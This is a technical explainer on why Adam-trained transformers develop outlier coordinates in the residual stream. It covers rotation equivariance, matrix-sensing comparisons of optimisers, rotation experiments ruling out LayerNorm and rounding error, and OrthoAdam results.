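Many of these optimisers are forms of steepest descent. Among all steps of a fixed size, steepest descent takes the one that reduces the loss fastest to first order. Which step that is depends on the norm used to measure size. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, gives a step along the negative gradient. The spectral norm, the largest singular value, gives the Muon step. If the norm is the largest absolute entry, every entry can change by the full amount without increasing the step's size. The best step then moves every weight by the same distance, against the sign of its gradient, as Adam's first step does.

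A norm passes Singh's test if its value never changes when the matrix is rotated from the right. The spectral and Frobenius norms pass because they depend only on singular values, which rotation preserves. The maximum norm fails because the row (1, 1) has a maximum of 1 but becomes (1.41, 0) after a 45-degree rotation. If a norm passes, its steepest-descent rule is equivariant, provided the rule breaks ties equivariantly. The converse is false, since a rule that always steps uphill along the gradient is equivariant but no norm produces it.

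Shampoo is equivariant under rotation, though this is less obvious. It multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices that it accumulates from earlier gradients. Its norm is not rotation-invariant when those matrices are held fixed, but rotating the factors also rotates the matrices, which makes the optimiser equivariant.

### Nine optimisers on one recovery problem

To test whether equivariance affects the solution, Singh trained factored models on matrix sensing, the task of recovering an unknown matrix from random weighted sums of its entries. The target was a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3, which has 231 degrees of freedom, and the model was trained on 462 sums. If the rank is not restricted to 3, infinitely many matrices fit those sums exactly, so the optimiser determines which one the model finds. Each factor had 40 columns and started close to zero, and nothing in the loss favoured low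 rank.

The table gives the relative distance between each fitted matrix and the target, averaged over three random seeds. It also gives the effective rank, which is higher when a matrix's singular values are closer to equal. A matrix whose r nonzero singular values are all equal has an effective rank of r.

| Optimiser | Predicted equivariant | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
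| Muon | yes | 0.000 | 3.0 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.131 | 4.5 |
| Scalar-Adam | yes | 0.201 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.286 | 7.0 |
| Lion (sign of an average of gradients) | no | 0.425 | 10.6 |
| Signum (sign of the momentum) | no | 0.445 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp (Adam without momentum) | no | 0.527 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor (second moments from row and column sums) | no | 0.543 | 10.7 |
| Adam | no | 0.573 | 14.4 |

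The two groups' errors do not overlap, but they come close. The worst run with an equivariant optimiser had an error of 0.313, and the best run with a coordinate-wise optimiser had an error of 0.337.

For each optimiser, Singh reports the learning rate with the lowest recovery error, which can't be identified without knowing the target. The choice of rate matters little for Adam, whose error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at five rates spanning a factor of 100. But Muon's error rises to about 0.91, worse than Adam's, at the rate that fits the data in the fewest steps. The other eight optimisers stay in their predicted groups even when the rate is chosen for the fastest fit.

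Gradient descent finds low-rank solutions because it learns strong patterns first. If a pattern has strength w = uv and target strength s, with u and v equal, gradient descent makes w grow in proportion to w(s − w), so a pattern with twice the target strength has twice the initial growth rate. If two patterns with targets 1 and 0.5 both start at one millionth, the weaker one is still at 0.001 when the stronger one reaches 0.5. Under sign updates, u and v instead grow at a constant speed, so both patterns reach 0.5 at the same time, and the weaker one has then reached its target.

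Applying a function to each entry of an update can also raise its rank directly. For example, the 3 × 3 matrix with entries i + j − 3.5, where i is the row and j the column, has rank 2, but the matrix of its signs has rank 3.

### How much of the gap comes from the broken symmetry

Adam and scalar-Adam differ only in what they divide by. Singh connects them with a family of optimisers that divide by

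(√v̂ + ε)^p (s̄ + ε)^(1−p)

where s̄ is the square root of the average of v̂ over all weights. At p = 1 this is Adam, and at p = 0 it is scalar-Adam. With the learning rate fixed at 0.001, the recovery error fell steadily from 0.576 to 0.201 as p went from 1 to 0. Separate step sizes for separate weights are therefore responsible for the difference, since momentum and overall adaptivity did not change.

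Lowering p makes the step sizes more equal, but at p = 0 it also restores the symmetry. To separate these effects, Singh gave each row of U and V its own second moment, averaged over the k hidden axes. Rows still differ in step size, but rotating the hidden axes preserves the length of every row of the gradient, so the rule is equivariant. This rule's error was 0.461, compared with 0.570 for Adam and 0.201 for scalar-Adam at their best rates. Restoring the symmetry closed only about 30% of the gap in recovery, but about 60% of the gap in effective rank. The 30% is rough because the three seeds had a standard deviation of 0.106, about as large as the improvement.

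Most of the difference in recovery on this problem therefore comes from unequal step sizes, which an optimiser could still have while treating all hidden axes alike. For the residual stream, the equivalent optimiser would store one second moment for each MLP neuron's incoming weights and another for its outgoing weights. It would still adapt to each neuron but would have no preferred coordinates in the stream.

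### Exceptions in both directions

Signum is not equivariant, yet it can recover the target almost perfectly if its learning rate decays slowly enough. On the 40 × 40 problem, its error was 0.445 when the decay was spread over 20,000 steps, 0.054 over 40,000 and zero over 60,000. On problems from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256, it recovered the target in all ten seeds within 40,000 steps. Singh tested whether signum's momentum had collapsed to a single pattern, which taking signs would preserve, but the leading pattern carried only 10 to 24% of the squared norm of the signed updates. Signum's success remains unexplained, and it disappeared when the target was not exactly low-rank.

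Shampoo is equivariant, but it did worse than Adam at four of the five larger sizes when the damping constant it adds to its accumulated matrices was left at 1. Singh also built an equivariant optimiser that rescales each factor using the other, and its error of 0.61 was worse than Adam's too. Equivariance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for finding the low-rank solution. It guarantees that the hidden axes have no influence, but the result also depends on how fast the update rule grows weak patterns relative to strong ones.

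The best rate of growth depends on the target. When Singh added a spread of weak patterns to the rank-3 matrix, gradient descent overtook Muon once those patterns made up about 4% of the target's squared norm.

Large steps do not explain Adam's different solution either. Singh trained factored models to fill in missing entries of four hyperspectral images, which record each pixel at many wavelengths, and compared the optimisers at equal training loss. At a learning rate of one millionth, scalar-Adam's matrix was within 0.06% of gradient descent's in every case. Adam's was 5 to 18% away, and reducing its learning rate further on two of the images made little difference. When each method used its best learning rate, which one predicted the missing entries better depended on the image and on how many entries were used for training.

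### Twins in attention heads

Singh ran the same test on a real transformer, training pairs of networks that start with the same function but different stored weights. In one copy, Singh multiplied both the query and key matrices of each head by a random rotation, which leaves W_QᵀW_K unchanged. Both copies were trained on the same data in the same order. Since rounding errors alone can make two runs diverge, a second pair provides a baseline. Neither copy in that pair is rotated, but one starts with its weights perturbed by about one part in ten million.

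The networks had two layers, four heads per layer and a width of 64, and they learned addition modulo 47. After one step of Adam, the outputs of the rotated pair differed by 0.36%, about 12,000 times as much as those of the perturbed pair. After 1,500 steps, the rotated pair's query-key products differed by 56% on average, so the heads differed in more than their coordinates. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the perturbed ones.

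With Muon, the rotated pair also ended far apart, with outputs differing by 85%, but the perturbed pair differed by 87%. Comparison with this baseline shows that Muon had amplified rounding errors and that the rotation itself had no visible effect.

The hidden axes thus had a large effect on Adam's weights, but the rotated twins performed almost equally well. Their accuracy on held-out sums differed by at most 0.23 percentage points. In a six-layer model trained on text, the two copies had validation losses of 1.579 and 1.585. Singh also averaged the weights of the text twins after rotating their heads to agree as closely as possible. The averaged model's loss was 0.052 higher than the mean of the twins' losses, whereas averaging two models from unrelated random starts raised the loss by 1.72. When the twins shared their first 100 training steps before the rotation, the increase fell to about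 0.003. At least by this measure, the twins' solutions differ, but far less than those of unrelated runs.

Adam also learned changes of higher rank. The heads start with random matrices at full rank, so Singh measured the effective rank of the change in W_QᵀW_K during training, averaged over heads and three seeds. It was 12.3 for SGD, 14.2 for scalar-Adam and 17.1 for Adam. A head in this network has 16 hidden axes, so the change can have a rank of at most 32. Muon reached 17.8 after the same number of steps, but at the same training loss it had 14.3 and Adam had 17.3. The ordering matches the sensing results, but each optimiser ran at only one conventional learning rate, and the networks mostly memorised their training data, getting only about 40% of the held-out sums right.

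### The maximum-norm view

A separate line of theory is about what Adam converges to after very long training. It studies linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight vector w and use the sign of the result as the label. If some w classifies every training example correctly, so do many others. Training can then lower the loss indefinitely by making w longer, so only the direction of w converges.

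Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, identified this direction for Adam. With inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, the margin of w is the score of its worst-classified example relative to the size of w:

margin = minᵢ yᵢ(w · xᵢ) / ‖w‖

Gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin, where the margin is defined using the Euclidean length as ‖w‖. Zhang and colleagues proved that Adam instead maximises the margin defined using the largest absolute entry of w as ‖w‖. Their proof assumes that every step uses the whole dataset, that the learning rate shrinks over time, and that ε is zero.

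A preference for dense weights follows from the definition of the margin, though the theorem doesn't state it. The norm is the size of the largest weight, so other weights can grow to that size without increasing it. Suppose every example has one strong feature, equal to its label, and 99 weak ones, equal to 0.1 times its label. Gradient descent gives the strong feature ten times the weight of each weak one, so the strong feature contributes about half of the score. Adam gives all 100 features the same weight, so the strong feature contributes about 9%.

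AdamW, the variant used to train most language models, shrinks all weights slightly at each step. According to Zhang and colleagues, Xie and Li showed in 2024 that if AdamW's weights converge, they satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under a limit on the size of the largest weight. This limit again confines the weights to a cube aligned with the stored axes.

How far these results apply in practice depends on the details of training. With a positive ε, gradients eventually become small enough for ε to dominate the denominator, and Adam then acts like gradient descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* shows that this change can have little effect for a very long time. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, Adam's updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to the square of log(1/ε). The classifier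 still nearly maximises the maximum-norm margin at that point. Getting closer to the best Euclidean margin than any maximum-norm solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is usually 10⁻⁸. It takes this long because the weight vector is already long and the weights move slowly, so its direction changes slowly.

Small batches are a more serious complication. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with a batch size of one converges to the Euclidean solution rather than the maximum-norm solution. Signum converges to the maximum-norm solution at any batch size. Language models train on batches that are large but far smaller than the dataset, so neither the single-example nor the full-batch case describes them. The whole analysis also assumes that the model classifies every training example correctly, which language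 models never do when predicting the next token.

### From dependence to alignment

These results don't show that Adam aligns anything with the stored coordinates. Singh measures the products UVᵀ and W_QᵀW_K, where the hidden axes cancel out. Effective rank has the same limitation, because rotation leaves singular values unchanged. A network could have the higher rank that Adam produces and still have hidden coordinates that look like random directions.

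One of Singh's controls shows that Adam's solution can depend on the basis without favouring any particular one. Singh ran Adam on 12 sensing problems, starting from the original factors, from randomly rotated copies, and from copies with reordered and sign-flipped columns. Both changes moved the starting weights by about the same distance. Rotation changed the fitted matrix by 33% on average, while reordering and sign-flipping left it the same up to rounding error. The average recovery error was 0.544 from the original factors and 0.537 from the rotated copies, a difference well within the variation between problems.

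We should expect this, because the initial weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction. Rotating a random start gives another random start, so no hidden basis can be better than another on average. The result doesn't show whether Adam aligned the factors with their stored axes, since it could have done so to the same degree from every start.

Symmetry also does not determine whether Adam's solutions align with the coordinate axes. Adam treats reordered and sign-flipped coordinates alike, so over many random seeds its solutions must show the same symmetry. This is consistent with vectors along single axes, such as (1, 0, 0), if all axes are equally common, but also with vectors along the diagonals, such as (1, −1, 1), which are as far from the axes as possible. In 768 dimensions, a diagonal is 87.9 degrees from its nearest axis.

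If anything, equal-sized steps favour the diagonals. For a single token, let a be the values inside a layer and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream. The gradient for the layer's writing matrix is then δaᵀ. A step of gradient descent changes what the layer writes for this token by a multiple of δ, so a coordinate with 20 times the gradient moves 20 times as far. Adam's first step changes it by a multiple of the signs of δ, so every coordinate moves equally far. A vector of equal-sized entries, half of them negative, has a kurtosis of 1, and a random rotation would raise it to about 3. This would count as a privileged basis in the statistical sense, but with thinner tails than a Gaussian, whereas trained transformers have far heavier tails than a Gaussian.

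The same preference makes it harder to explain why some coordinates carry meaning. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a residual coordinate inherits its meaning from a few neurons. This requires sparse connections between neurons and coordinates, but equal-sized steps strengthen weak connections as quickly as strong ones.

The two kinds of theory also concern different coordinates. In a linear classifier, each coordinate is a feature of the data, and the data can favour some axes over others. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) demonstrated this in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* by rotating the inputs to a small network. The data does not define the residual stream's coordinates, so any special role for them has to emerge during training.

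In Adam's later steps, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves further than one whose gradient fluctuates. If the steady gradients were concentrated in a few residual coordinates, those coordinates could grow larger than the rest. Whether that happens depends on the gradients that transformers produce in training, which cannot be predicted from the loss of equivariance.

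## Training experiments that rule out normalisation and rounding error

Researchers suspected Adam before most of this theory existed, because of experiments that Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2023. The team trained transformers from scratch and tested the possible causes of special coordinates one at a time. Neither LayerNorm nor rounding error in the residual stream explained the outliers, which left Adam as the main candidate.

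### Large values at single coordinates

The experiments started from the outliers that Dettmers and colleagues had found in 2022. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know why these large values occur at single stored coordinates. In *LLM int8 and emergent features*, Dettmers (2022) had speculated about what the values do. If a coordinate always has a large value of the same sign, a layer can multiply it by a suitable weight to push unneeded features to where the next nonlinearity removes them. This doesn't explain why the values lie on the axes, because a reading matrix can pick out any direction of the stream, so a large value along any other direction would work just as well.

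If training favoured no axes, a large feature should spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each. At a width of 1,280, a feature of size 60 would add only about 1.7 to a typical coordinate.

Their 200-million-parameter model had that width. Dettmers had reported that in small models, the outliers often appear in different coordinates in different layers. About 60% of layers have outliers in the same coordinate at 2.7 to 6 billion parameters, and all of them do at around 6.7 billion. Elhage and colleagues still found enough outliers in their small model to study. They ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and counted every coordinate that exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once. Later layers had more of these coordinates, and a typical layer had 20 to 60, or about 2 to 5% of the total.

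This criterion is much looser than that of Dettmers and colleagues, since a single token is enough to meet it. It also depends on the scale of the stream. Over 131,072 tokens, a Gaussian coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 would almost certainly never reach 6, but one with a standard deviation of 1.5 would do so about eight times. Elhage and colleagues got similar results with a wide range of thresholds, but their main evidence is the kurtosis, which fell from far above 3 to almost exactly 3 under a random rotation.

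### Replacing LayerNorm

LayerNorm seemed the most likely cause of the outlier coordinates because it is the one notable step in a standard transformer's forward computation that depends on the residual stream's coordinate system. Its separate gain for each coordinate seemed especially likely to be responsible, since the outlier coordinates in BERT had unusually large gains.

Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with single-gain normalisation, which treats all rotated bases alike. If LayerNorm's treatment of the coordinates caused the outliers, the new model's activations should have had a kurtosis near 3. The new model performed as well as the original, but its activations had equally heavy or slightly heavier tails.

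He et al. repeated the comparison in models of about 130 million parameters and reached the same conclusion. A version of RMSNorm with no learned scale produced the highest kurtosis of the normalisation layers they compared.

The experiment of Elhage and colleagues shows that outliers can arise without separate gains when Adam is the optimiser, but the gains may still contribute. In *From Attention to Activation*, replacing separate gains with a single one lowered the average kurtosis of a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model from 230 to 140, which is still far above the normal distribution's value of 3. *From Attention to Activation* also found that separate gains can bring outliers back under an optimiser that otherwise prevents them.

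Removing normalisation altogether has a larger effect. He and colleagues built a transformer block without it, keeping training stable by scaling down each layer's output and controlling the attention scores separately. At 1.2 billion parameters, this model matched an ordinary model's perplexity of 13.9, and its kurtosis never rose much above 20. In some layers, the ordinary model's kurtosis peaked at more than 100 times the level of the modified model's. This is consistent with the result of Elhage and colleagues, because a normalisation layer that treats all rotated bases alike can affect how large some direction grows but can't make that direction a stored axis.

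### Rotating a trained model

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding error as another explanation. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between neighbouring representable values widen as the values grow. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the gap is 0.25 between 32 and 64, but only about 0.0005 near 0.1.

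Suppose one feature has the value 60 and another has the value 0.1. If each has its own coordinate, bfloat16 stores both accurately. If a 45-degree rotation mixes them, the two coordinates become 42.36 and 42.50, which round to 42.25 and 42.5. Undoing the rotation gives 0.18 for the small feature instead of 0.1. Training might therefore favour networks that keep very large features in their own coordinates.

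Elhage and colleagues tested for rounding effects in the trained model with single-gain normalisation. They drew a random orthogonal matrix R and multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by R or its transpose. In exact arithmetic this leaves the network's function unchanged, so any change in the loss must come from rounding. The original loss was about 3.02 nats (a perplexity of about 20). Random rotations raised it slightly on average, by much less than the loss differs between models trained from different random seeds.

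The trained network therefore doesn't need its large values to lie at single coordinates to compute accurately, probably because the stream is so wide. With only two coordinates, mixing leaves both of them large. With 1,280, a rotation spreads a value of 60 across all of them, adding only about 1.7 to each. Because bfloat16 stores numbers between 1 and 2 to within 0.004, the small features lose very little precision.

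### Training with rotations in place

Rotating a finished network cannot show whether rounding shaped it during training, when gradients also pass back through the stream and their entries can differ by many orders of magnitude. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. The rotations don't change which functions a network can represent, because each one is next to a matrix that could absorb it.

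In the shared-rotation model, every layer uses the same matrix R. A layer that would normally compute Wh from the stream h computes WRh instead, and a layer that would normally add a vector o to the stream adds Rᵀo. Adam trains W, while R stays fixed.

If we define z = Rh, each layer computes Wz, and adding Rᵀo to h adds RRᵀo = o to z. So z follows the same equations as the stream of an ordinary transformer, and Adam receives the same gradients for W, provided that normalisation treats all rotated bases alike. Apart from rounding, the shared-rotation model is then equivalent to an ordinary transformer with a randomly rotated stream. The computer stores and adds the stream's values in the coordinates of h, but the layers' weights act on the coordinates of z.

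The outliers should appear in h if rounding in the stream caused them, and in z if the cause acts on the stored weights. Elhage and colleagues measured the kurtosis of both, measuring z just before the input matrix of each MLP layer. They did the same for an independent-rotations model, in which each read and each write uses its own random rotation.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's stored coordinates | Kurtosis in the coordinates where MLP layers read |
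|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | far above 3 | the same coordinates |
| Shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | about as high as in the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

In the shared-rotation model, the heavy tails appeared in the weights' coordinates, z. Elhage and colleagues considered this strong evidence against the rounding hypothesis. It is strong evidence against rounding in the stream as the cause, but the test doesn't cover rounding in the weights' gradients and updates. The computer still stores these in the coordinates of z, as in an ordinary model, so any outliers caused by rounding them would also appear in z.

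The loss provides some evidence against that possibility too. Both rotated models had slightly different losses from the ordinary one early in training, but within about a billion tokens the difference had shrunk to what Elhage and colleagues believed was noise. The equations predict this for the shared-rotation model. The independent-rotations model is more informative, because its layers have to work in many unrelated bases. If networks relied on special coordinates to limit rounding error, this model should have done worse. Elhage and colleagues called its normal performance moderate evidence against the rounding hypothesis.

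They also concluded that special coordinates are a side effect of training, and that transformers don't need them to work well. De Varda and colleagues later found that the native axes gain most of their advantage during training, which is consistent with this conclusion, though their finding concerns content rather than outliers.

The unchanged loss is consistent with the results of Maes and colleagues. They found that Adam trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model 16% more slowly when they randomly rotated the whole space of weights, which mixed weights from different neurons and layers. Rotating only the weights that enter each neuron, separately for each neuron, did not slow training. A rotation in front of an MLP layer's input matrix likewise mixes only weights that enter the same neuron.

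Maes and colleagues did see slower training when they rotated the weights leaving each unit. This matches the independent rotations in an MLP's output matrix, but in an input matrix it mixes the weights of different neurons, which Elhage and colleagues never did. Both results make sense if Adam's speed depends mostly on the neuron axes and very little on the coordinates of the residual stream.

### Why layers must share a basis

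The position of the heavy tails in both rotated models is consistent with Adam being the cause. Adam scales each weight's update separately, so it can favour only the axes in which the weights are stored. In the shared-rotation model, those are the axes of z, where the outliers appeared. The stream's own coordinates are a random rotation of z, which explains their kurtosis of 3.

In the independent-rotations model, each matrix has its own stored axes on the side facing the stream, so Adam can favour a different set of directions at each one. Suppose 20 writing matrices each learn to add 1 along their first stored coordinate. If they share a basis, the stream receives 20 at a single coordinate. If each has its own random rotation, they write along 20 nearly perpendicular directions. Their sum has a length of about 4.5 and adds only about 0.12 to a typical coordinate of any basis in which a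 layer reads.

Layers can also reinforce one another through the gradients. If a layer's reading weights respond strongly to one coordinate, changes at that coordinate strongly affect the loss, so training pushes earlier layers to write there. When all layers share a basis, that direction is also a stored axis for the earlier layers, and Adam can strengthen it in each of them. When the bases differ, it is a stored axis only for the reading layer. This could explain why the independent-rotations model still had small tails, although Elhage and colleagues did not test how the tails arise. They describe the layers as "colluding" to establish the outliers, since each layer has only a small effect alone.

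Released models show a similar pattern. Dettmers reported that outlier values grew from about 15 in a 6-billion-parameter model to about 60 in a 13-billion-parameter model, and that all layers came to use the same coordinates over the same range. The models also differed in size, so this is only suggestive. The independent-rotations experiment is better evidence because it kept model size fixed and changed only whether the layers shared a basis.

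But Adam is not the only process that could supply the required shared basis. Any slight preference for the stored axes of each weight matrix would build up across layers in the same way, including one caused by rounding in the weight updates.

### A case by elimination

Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam because their experiments had not ruled it out and it was the strongest remaining basis-dependent operation they knew of. They did not train a model with any other optimiser, so their argument depends on having considered every plausible cause. They acknowledged that some unidentified mechanism might also be at work. Dropout, for example, sets randomly chosen entries to zero during training, so a model that uses it on the residual stream treats the stored coordinates differently from other directions.

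They called their conclusion provisional, and they were more confident that numerical precision was not the main cause than that Adam was. Caples and Neuhaus later compared Adam with SGD and found heavy tails only with Adam. They say the 2023 work had already suggested training with SGD to isolate Adam's effect.

The evidence also comes from one model size, with a single training run for each type of rotation. The difference between the shared and independent rotations is probably too large to be due to the random seed, but the slightly heavier tails without LayerNorm could easily be due to it.

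Kurtosis can miss a large value that is spread over many coordinates. The independent-rotations model could have a value of 60 along some fixed direction at every token and still have a kurtosis of about 3, if that direction was random relative to the stored axes. The experiments therefore explain why large values lie at single coordinates, but they don't show whether a transformer without special coordinates would still have a few very large directions. Comparing the average size of the stream along its largest directions in the ordinary and independent-rotations models would test this.

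## Training experiments that change the optimiser

Elhage and colleagues arrived at Adam by ruling out other causes. A more direct test is to train the same network with a different optimiser and see whether outliers still appear. Two groups did this in 2024, with models of 12 million and 130 million parameters. Both found heavy tails with Adam and almost none with gradient descent. The group with the larger model also ran Adam along rotated axes, which gives more evidence about why Adam matters. It also found settings in which outliers appear anyway.

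### Replacing Adam with gradient descent

Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories simple enough that models of this size can learn to write coherent ones. With Adam, a few coordinates of the residual stream grew steadily during training, and the excess kurtosis ended above 100. They then trained the same model to the same loss using SGD with momentum, which took about 16 times as many steps. This was practical only because a run with Adam took less than 15 minutes on one GPU. With SGD, the excess kurtosis stayed near 0 throughout, as expected if the coordinates were no different from random directions.

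Matching the loss was important because outliers grow during training. After an equal number of steps, the SGD model would have learned much less, and it might have lacked outliers only because it was at an earlier stage. Matching the loss meant training the SGD model for 16 times as many steps, which gave outliers more time to appear.

Caples and Neuhaus say they have "conclusively" shown Adam to be the cause of the privileged basis. It is hard to dispute that, in their model, the choice of optimiser decided whether outliers appeared. But they trained one small model on one narrow dataset, while the outliers that trouble engineers occur in models hundreds of times larger. They also measured only kurtosis, so their result covers the statistical kind of privilege but not content.

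Replacing Adam with SGD also changes more than how the optimiser treats the axes, because Adam, unlike SGD, adapts its overall step size as gradients grow or shrink. The experiment shows that something about Adam produces outliers, most likely its separate scaling of each weight. Scalar-Adam, which removes only that separate scaling, would have been a cleaner comparison.

Another experiment, raised in the discussion of their result, is to start training with Adam and then switch to SGD. The prediction was that the outliers would persist. SGD favours no axes, so it should neither create the alignment nor tend to undo it once it exists. If this is right, the optimiser used early in training could still affect the network long after the switch.

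### Four optimisers at 130 million parameters

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul and colleagues compared more optimisers in a larger model. They trained versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of web text. To isolate the optimiser's effect, they first switched to single-gain normalisation and altered the softmax in attention, because the standard versions of both might contribute to outliers.

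The proportions from an ordinary softmax must add up to one even if no token is relevant, and heads with nothing to do tend to put their attention on the first token. The modified version adds 1 to the denominator:

softmax-1(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

If a head gives four tokens a score of −5 each, the ordinary softmax assigns each of them 25% of the attention. The modified softmax assigns each about 0.7%, so the head contributes almost nothing. In two models that differed only in this formula, the first token received 46% of all attention with the ordinary softmax and 4% with the modified one.

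After making both changes, they trained the model with four standard optimisers. Two of them use momentum, and two divide by a second moment.

| Optimiser | Momentum | Second moment | Kurtosis | Largest absolute value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | yes | yes | 140 | 432 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | no | yes | 70.5 | 302 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | yes | no | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD | no | no | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |

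Heavy tails appeared only with the optimisers that divide by a second moment. Momentum seems to make the tails heavier, since Adam's kurtosis is twice that of RMSProp, but momentum alone has little effect. Each row gives one result with no spread over random seeds, so the factor of two is uncertain. The gap between 70.5 and 5.0 is probably much too large to be due to the seed.

The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others, but plain SGD still ended with a much higher perplexity than Adam. Its low kurtosis could therefore partly reflect a weaker model. This objection doesn't apply to SGD with momentum, which reached the lowest perplexity of the four. A transformer of this size can thus lack outlier dimensions and still predict text as well as an Adam-trained one, given the extra training.

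The kurtosis of 5.0 for SGD with momentum is small but still higher than the theory predicts. With an equivariant optimiser and single-gain normalisation, a stored coordinate should behave like a random direction. At GPT-2's width of 768, the kurtosis of a random direction varies around 3 with a standard deviation of only about 0.18, so chance does not explain the excess, and something else in the training must have favoured the stored axes slightly. Dropout and rounding error are possible causes, but the comparison does not show whether either was responsible. Caples and Neuhaus saw no such excess with the same optimiser in their smaller model.

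### Running Adam along rotated axes

Kaul and colleagues wanted an optimiser that trains as fast as Adam but leaves the stream without outliers. They designed OrthoAdam, which draws a random orthogonal matrix Q for each weight matrix before training and keeps it fixed. At every step it does the following:

1. It computes the gradient g in the stored axes, as usual.
2. It rotates the gradient to get ḡ = Qg.
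3. It updates Adam's two running averages, m and v, using ḡ instead of g.
4. It computes Adam's step in the rotated axes, s̄ = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).
5. It rotates the step back, s = Qᵀs̄, and changes the weights by −ηs.

The network is unchanged, and its weights stay in their stored coordinates. Only the axes along which Adam measures and scales the gradients differ.

The published algorithm treats the weights as a list of n numbers and Q as an n × n matrix, which would have more than five trillion entries for a 768 × 3,072 writing matrix. An appendix instead describes the rotation for a writing layer as a d × d matrix, where d is the width of the stream. Q therefore mixes the weights that connect one neuron to the different stream coordinates, but not those of different neurons.

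For example, suppose a neuron has 768 outgoing weights. The gradients of 767 of them fluctuate with a typical size of 1, while the gradient of the last has a typical size of 0.01. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so the last weight takes steps about as large as the others. After a random rotation, each squared gradient is on average a weighted mean of all 768 original squared gradients, which is close to 1 for every rotated coordinate. Adam then divides every rotated gradient by about 1, so after the step is rotated back, the last weight moves about a hundredth as far as the others.

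OrthoAdam loses most of Adam's adaptation to single stream coordinates but still adapts to each neuron as a whole, because it doesn't mix different neurons. In practice it behaves much like an optimiser with a single second moment for all of a neuron's outgoing weights. Strictly, it is still not equivariant, because it has favoured axes, which are random relative to the stored ones and different for each matrix. The independent rotations that Elhage and colleagues built into a network have the same effect on training, because running Adam on a matrix behind a fixed rotation gives the same steps as rotating the gradient, applying Adam, and rotating the step back.

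OrthoAdam is a better control than SGD because it keeps Adam's momentum, overall adaptation and nearly all of its speed, and changes only the axes along which it scales gradients. In the 130-million-parameter comparison, kurtosis fell from 140 to 3.0, while perplexity rose only from 26.6 to 26.8. This is the most direct evidence that Adam produces outlier dimensions by scaling gradients along the stored axes, rather than through another difference from SGD.

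The largest absolute value fell too, from 432 to 43.5, apparently because OrthoAdam mostly spreads the size of the stream over its coordinates rather than shrinking it. A kurtosis of 3.0 suggests roughly Gaussian entries, and the largest of 768 Gaussian values is typically about 3.4 times their standard deviation. A maximum of 43.5 then implies a typical entry of about 13 and a vector length of about 350. The Adam model's vectors have a length of at least 432, because one entry alone is that large. The same method gives a length of only about 110 under plain SGD, which suggests that SGD produces a smaller stream. These estimates are rough because the published figures summarise many layers and tokens.

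### Results at larger sizes

Kaul and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models of four sizes for longer, on 21 to 126 billion tokens, all with single-gain normalisation. The table compares ordinary softmax and Adam with the modified softmax and OrthoAdam, and separates the first token of each text from the rest.

| Parameters | Width | Adam, first token | Adam, other tokens | OrthoAdam, first token | OrthoAdam, other tokens |
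|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 512 | 314 | 78 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| 130 million | 768 | 515 | 142 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| 350 million | 1,024 | 820 | 162 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 1,657 | 352 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

At every size, the two changes together lowered perplexity by about 0.1. At 1.4 billion parameters, for example, it fell from 13.4 to 13.3. Training also slowed modestly, from 7.5 to 6.0 steps per second at 130 million parameters.

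Much of the apparent growth in kurtosis with scale under Adam is due to the measure, whose upper limit is close to the width of the vector, which increases with model size. Kurtosis divided by width is 15 to 18% for ordinary tokens at all four sizes, with no clear trend, but for the first token it rises from 61 to 81%. In these models, scale therefore makes the first token's vector more concentrated but has little effect on the others.

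The two smaller OrthoAdam models had a kurtosis somewhat above 3. Most of the excess seems to come from their last layers, where kurtosis rises slightly for reasons Kaul and colleagues leave to future work. Training length may contribute, since the 130-million-parameter model with the same settings had a kurtosis of 3.0 after 5 billion tokens but 7.3 after 42 billion. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the two larger models trained on even more text and stayed near 3.

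The changes also made the models much easier to compress. When Kaul and colleagues rounded the weights of the 1.4-billion-parameter models to 4 bits, which allows only 16 levels, the perplexity of the Adam model rose from 13.4 to 3,578, while that of the OrthoAdam model rose from 13.3 to 13.6. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on kurtosis. However, rounding doesn't always do this much damage to a model with high kurtosis. A 130-million-parameter model with the Llama 2 architecture had a kurtosis of 170 under Adam, and the same rounding raised its perplexity only from 17.4 to 21.5.

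### Outliers that OrthoAdam does not prevent

OrthoAdam reduces kurtosis to 3 only when combined with both changes to the architecture. When Kaul and colleagues undid either change alone in the 130-million-parameter model, the outliers returned.

| Normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-gain | modified | 140 | 3.0 |
| LayerNorm | modified | 245 | 188 |
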